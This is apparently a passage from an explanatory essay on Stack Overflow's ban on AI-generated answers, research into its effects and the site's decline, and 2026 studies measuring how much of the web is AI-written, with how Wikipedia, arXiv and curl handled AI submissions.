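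This design deals with ChatGPT's launch better, because ChatGPT reached every community in the study on the same day. It does not fully remove the problem, because communities chose whether to ban AI and usually had only about five weeks of data before a ban. The study also does not directly measure Stack Overflow. The busiest community in the matched sample received about 525 questions in its busiest week, far fewer than Stack Overflow received at the time.

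The more useful result may be that the effects of bans varied with ChatGPT's reliability. Ma and colleagues had two people rate ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 questions from across the network. In communities where ChatGPT was less reliable, bans brought more questions and no clear delay in answering them. Where it was more reliable, bans slowed accepted answers and brought no clear rise in questions. If that pattern holds, bans will slow accepted answers in more subjects as models improve.

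An earlier study, Wang and Zheng's *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (2024), used a different method on the same network and found that bans reduced both the number and the quality of questions and answers. Wang and Zheng suggest that some human answers were worse than the AI answers they replaced. According to Ma and colleagues, Stack Overflow dominated that study's data, which may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. It also means that the five-day problem applies here.

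Ma and colleagues provide some evidence that bans reduced AI-generated text. Their detector flagged 3.6% of 230,000 answers across the network, and after the bans, flags became much rarer in communities with a ban than in those without one. Some flags must be false positives, so 3.6% is a poor estimate of how much AI text there was, but detector errors alone would not readily explain the sudden gap between the two groups.

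### Stack Overflow's decline

Stack Overflow was shrinking, whether or not the ban contributed. R. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that its activity fell 25% relative to comparison sites within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to HUN-REN KRTK's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Knowledge Sharing* (2024). According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of an earlier version of the study, the comparison sites were two mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT handled less well, and Russian and Chinese counterparts of Stack Overflow, whose users had more trouble reaching ChatGPT.

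The 25% fall includes any effect of the ban, which was in force for nearly all of those six months. But the fall was greatest for popular programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, where ChatGPT was strongest. The ban covered every language equally, so this pattern suggests that people were taking their questions to the chatbot.

By December 2025 users were asking fewer than 4,000 questions a month. In early 2023 they were posting about 28,000 answers a week, based on the company's estimate that 700 AI answers made up 2.5% of the total.

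The decline began before ChatGPT. The company's own data show the number of frequent answerers falling steadily from late 2016, and *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) found that ChatGPT accelerated an existing fall in contributions. It also found that questions became longer and harder. People seem to be asking chatbots their easy questions and bringing the difficult ones to Stack Overflow, where a pasted chatbot answer is less likely to help.

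### The ban in 2026

As of 29 July 2026, Stack Overflow still prohibited all use of generative AI in posts, including having a chatbot reword a person's answer. Other sites on the network set their own rules. Stack Overflow no longer describes the policy as temporary, but it still gives the reason from December 2022, that AI answers are too rarely correct. The moderators wrote that about a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, and Stack Overflow now applies it to every language model without citing a newer error rate.

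Stack Overflow's help page, *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, warns that moderators will probably delete AI-generated posts, along with any reputation they earned, and may suspend repeat offenders. It also points out that anyone who wanted an answer from an AI could already have asked one, a reason for the policy that will still apply if AI answers become more accurate.

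In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced a partnership that gave OpenAI access to the site's content. Some users tried to replace their old answers with protest messages, and one said that this had led to a suspension, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. The ban and the partnership are commercially compatible, since a collection of human answers is worth more to an AI developer if it contains less chatbot text. But contributors understandably felt used, because they couldn't post ChatGPT's answers while the site was supplying their own to OpenAI.

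Since December 2025 Stack Overflow has also had its own chatbot, AI Assist, which it describes as a conversational search tool (Stack Overflow, 2026). The company has tested another tool, Answer Assistant, which drafts answers to users' questions, on other sites in its network. According to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, the experiment was initially limited to sites whose moderators agreed to take part, and each draft stays hidden until community members have verified and edited it. Volunteers still have to check the AI answers, but they do so before publication, whereas in December 2022 they had to find bad ones that had already been posted.

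## Whether AI-generated text flooded other platforms

In *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow*, Vincent reported the worry that plausible but incorrect AI text could drown out real users on other platforms too. He added that the outcome would depend on the platform and how well it could moderate. He left open whether better spam filters would help.

### The dispute over cheap text

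Vincent related the ban to a debate among AI researchers. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accepted that language models could produce misinformation but argued that they made it no easier to share, and that the harm comes from sharing. Others replied that text produced cheaply and in bulk is more likely to be shared. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, agreed with them in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, where he called Stack Overflow "a canary in a coal mine". He thought that programmers might stop if asked but propagandists would not, and that Twitter, Facebook and the wider web had few controls to stop them.

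LeCun assumes that writing a text and finding readers for it are separate steps. On Stack Overflow they are nearly the same step, because an answer appears under a question that people are already looking up. Making answers easier to write is enough to put more of them in front of readers.

The point holds better where a text has to attract its own readers. In April 2023 VICE's *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet and It Has an Obvious Tell* described a suspected spam network of at least 59,645 Twitter accounts. The online researcher who uncovered it had noticed accounts posting a phrase that ChatGPT uses when it refuses a request. Those accounts had few followers, so they probably reached few people however much they posted. Filippo Menczer, who directs Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, told VICE that chatbots would help bad actors get past platforms' weak moderation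 by making credible falsehoods cheaper to produce. He disagreed with LeCun about the danger but relied on LeCun's distinction in his remedy, which was to regulate how platforms spread content because he thought it was too late to control who generated it.

Both sides overlooked the people who read submissions before publication. A paper submitted to a repository or a bug report sent to a software project takes up an expert's time even if nobody else sees it.

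### Vincent's checks in 2023

Vincent returned to his warning on 25 April 2023, in an article about the phrase "As an AI language model". A few days earlier, a Twitter user had searched Amazon for the phrase and found reviews that ChatGPT seemed to have written. Vincent wrote that the predicted wave of spam had not yet arrived, but he too found the phrase in reviews and posts. Know Your Meme notes that he searched Twitter himself. VICE found an Amazon review of a waist trimmer that began with the chatbot agreeing to write something positive about the product.

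A search like this finds only people who carelessly left the phrase in and some who used it as a joke. It proved that AI-generated reviews existed but did not show how many there were.

Two months later, in *AI is killing the old web, and the new web struggles to be born* (2023), Vincent explained the threat in economic terms. The web's biggest sites had grown by letting masses of people contribute, but machines can produce more than people can. He cited a job advertisement for an "AI editor" who would produce 200 to 250 articles a week. Such articles would compete for attention with the work of the people whose writing had trained the models.

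To judge the quality of such text, Vincent showed a sample to Chris, a moderator of Reddit's hiking forum. The sample was a report on waterproof shoe brands for an imaginary company, written by AutoGPT, a system that uses OpenAI's models to carry out tasks on its own. Vincent found the report trite. Chris said it was filler that ignored the types of fabric and the difference between men's and women's shoes. It also got facts wrong and favoured brands with a bigger presence on the web. Chris expected anyone who followed its advice to get sore feet.

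One report by an early AI agent is weak evidence about the web, and Vincent did not list the report's factual errors. The exercise does illustrate the effort that checking takes, since Vincent could see that the report was dull but needed a hiker to tell him it was wrong.

He also gave several reasons for doubt. People spread plenty of misinformation themselves. The web had replaced what came before it, often for the better, and he gave his preference for Wikipedia over Encyclopaedia Britannica as an example. Better citations and more human oversight could improve AI text, and readers might pay for sources they trust if the web filled with junk. He also suspected that some companies were using AI to justify changes they wanted anyway. Reddit, for example, blamed AI firms in part when it raised its charges for data access, but it also wanted more revenue before going public. Even so, he concluded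 that the evidence so far pointed to a decline in the web's quality. That evidence consisted of examples, and large-scale measurements came later.

### How much of the web is AI-generated

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, examined 490,000 English-language pages for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. The sample included 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive. The researchers used the AI-text detector Open Pangram to score each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a sign of AI writing or substantial AI editing. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages reached that score. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% did.

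The 35% figure is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center cautions in its methodology that these pages are not a random subset. The researchers also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector, which agreed with Open Pangram 96% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two detectors that label nearly every page as human-written will agree on most pages however they label the rest.

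*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, reports a much higher share. Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language articles published between January 2020 and March 2026 and averaged the results of three detectors. The share of new articles written mainly by AI rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, then stayed near 50% from early 2025. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that people had rewritten.

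The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages. It used texts of known origin and pages from before 2022 to estimate and correct for its detectors' errors. It estimates that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published websites and found about 35% by mid-2025.

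| Study | What it counted | AI-generated or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English-language articles, early 2026 | 50% (mainly AI) |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
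| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what the researchers counted. A snapshot of the web includes many pages older than ChatGPT, which lower the AI-generated share. Graphite counted only new articles and lists, the kind of writing a chatbot can most easily produce in bulk.

Age cannot explain why Pew found 10% of English pages and Visokay and colleagues found 33%, because both studies included old pages from the same archive. Missed AI text is one possible reason. Suppose a detector flags a share *q* of all pages, and that it flags a share *c* of the AI pages and a share *f* of the human ones. The true share of AI pages is then

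$$r = \frac{q - f}{c - f}$$

Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so its false positive rate, *f*, is roughly 0.01. If it flags 10% of pages (*q* = 0.10), the true share of AI pages is 9% if the detector catches all of them and 15% if it catches 60%. For the true share to be 33%, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages.

Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages, which excluded 42% of the pages in the archive. Pew did not report a minimum length. If the short pages contained no AI text, 33% of the longer ones would be about 19% of the total. That is much closer to Pew's 10%, which still looks low, but I would not treat either number as exact.

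The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite found a plateau, while Visokay and colleagues found growth speeding up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. Both can be right, because the overall share keeps rising if half of new pages are AI-generated and only a quarter of existing ones are. But that rise should slow as the overall share approaches half, so a plateau in articles cannot account for the acceleration. AI text may be spreading to other kinds of page, or site owners may be rewriting old ones.

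All these figures are far below a well-known forecast from Europol, the EU's police agency. Its 2022 report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

### AI text, false text and readers

These percentages include accurate pages and pages that people wrote themselves and asked a chatbot to polish, so they don't measure how much of the web is false. If AI pages and human pages were wrong equally often, AI's share could rise from nothing to half without changing the share of false pages. There could still be many more false pages, because there would be more pages overall.

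Dolezal and colleagues tested accuracy by using a language model to pick out factual claims from their sampled pages and having 50 people check the claims against reliable sources. Months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher share of refuted claims. This is weak evidence against the general decline in accuracy that Vincent feared, because the researchers compared 33 monthly averages instead of comparing AI pages with human ones, and they did not count a claim as an error if the checkers could not verify it. They did find that AI pages were more cheerful than human pages and more similar to one another.

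It also matters whether anyone reads the pages, as LeCun argued. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group and 11.6% in the most connected, and poorly connected sites accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in AI text.

Search engines can still send people to AI-generated sites. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025 and classified 13.6% of the sites in the results as mostly AI-generated, based on 15 pages from each. Bing ranked these sites almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. At least one appeared in the first ten results for 44% of the questions. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and had published more than 290,000 posts, with an invented author for each site.

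Graphite says AI articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, and suggests this is why their growth stopped. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different search engines and different kinds of page. LeCun's point seems right for most AI pages, which probably have few readers, but not for those that a search engine treats like any other page.

### How communities responded

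Some platforms had the problem Vincent had warned about. When the link-sharing site Digg relaunched, its staff noticed AI agents and automated accounts within hours, according to a company blog post quoted by Rogelberg (2026) in Fortune. Spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so they could profit from posting there even if no Digg users read their posts. Wikipedia, arXiv and curl already had volunteers to check contributions, and each responded differently.

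Volunteer editors check Wikipedia articles, usually after publication. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) estimates that 4.4% of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 contained significant AI-generated text. These articles had fewer references and fewer links to other Wikipedia articles. Editors can easily spot a missing reference, but they have to read the source to check whether an existing one supports the text. In June 2023, Vincent quoted Amy Bruckman, a professor who studies online communities, who had no objection to AI first drafts as long as someone verified every point. English Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter rule in 2026, barring the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for light copyediting and translation. Under this rule, editors don't have to verify every point in an AI draft, but they still have to recognise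 one, which Stack Overflow's moderators found so contentious. The 2024 estimate predates the rule, so it can't show whether the rule has worked.

**arXiv** is a free repository that publishes research papers before peer review. Volunteers with advanced degrees first check whether each submission is suitable and in the right category, but not whether its results are correct. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reported for arXiv that monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to The Decoder, arXiv had already tightened its rules for review and position papers in computer science, relying on outside peer review to filter them. On 1 October 2026 it limited every submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris called a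 stopgap while arXiv worked out what to expect of authors who use AI.

The cap does not require anyone to identify AI text, so it avoids the false positives that divided Stack Overflow. But it restricts productive researchers as well as careless ones. In a blog post that began as a list of grievances Claude organised into a draft, Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to its moderators' spare time. That is a fair description of the policy, though the moderators' time is limited. Avasthi also notes that rejected papers count towards the cap, which gives authors a reason to hold back weak papers.

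Big research groups may get around the cap by having different co-authors submit their papers, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. The cap also does not limit total submissions, so it alone does not guarantee moderators less work. At two papers each, about 20,200 people could have submitted everything arXiv received in September.

**curl** is a free program for transferring data, built into a vast number of devices, and the project used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in 2025 that three or four members of the security team each spent between half an hour and a few hours reading every report. Only about one report in 20 that year had described a real flaw. Even at the lowest of those estimates, the team would spend 30 person-hours reading reports for every real flaw it found. The project stopped paying rewards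 at the end of January 2026. Like arXiv's cap, this doesn't require anyone to prove that a chatbot wrote a report. It removes the reason to submit dozens of guesses in the hope that one earns a reward, but it also takes money away from people who find real flaws, and each report that still arrives takes just as long to read.
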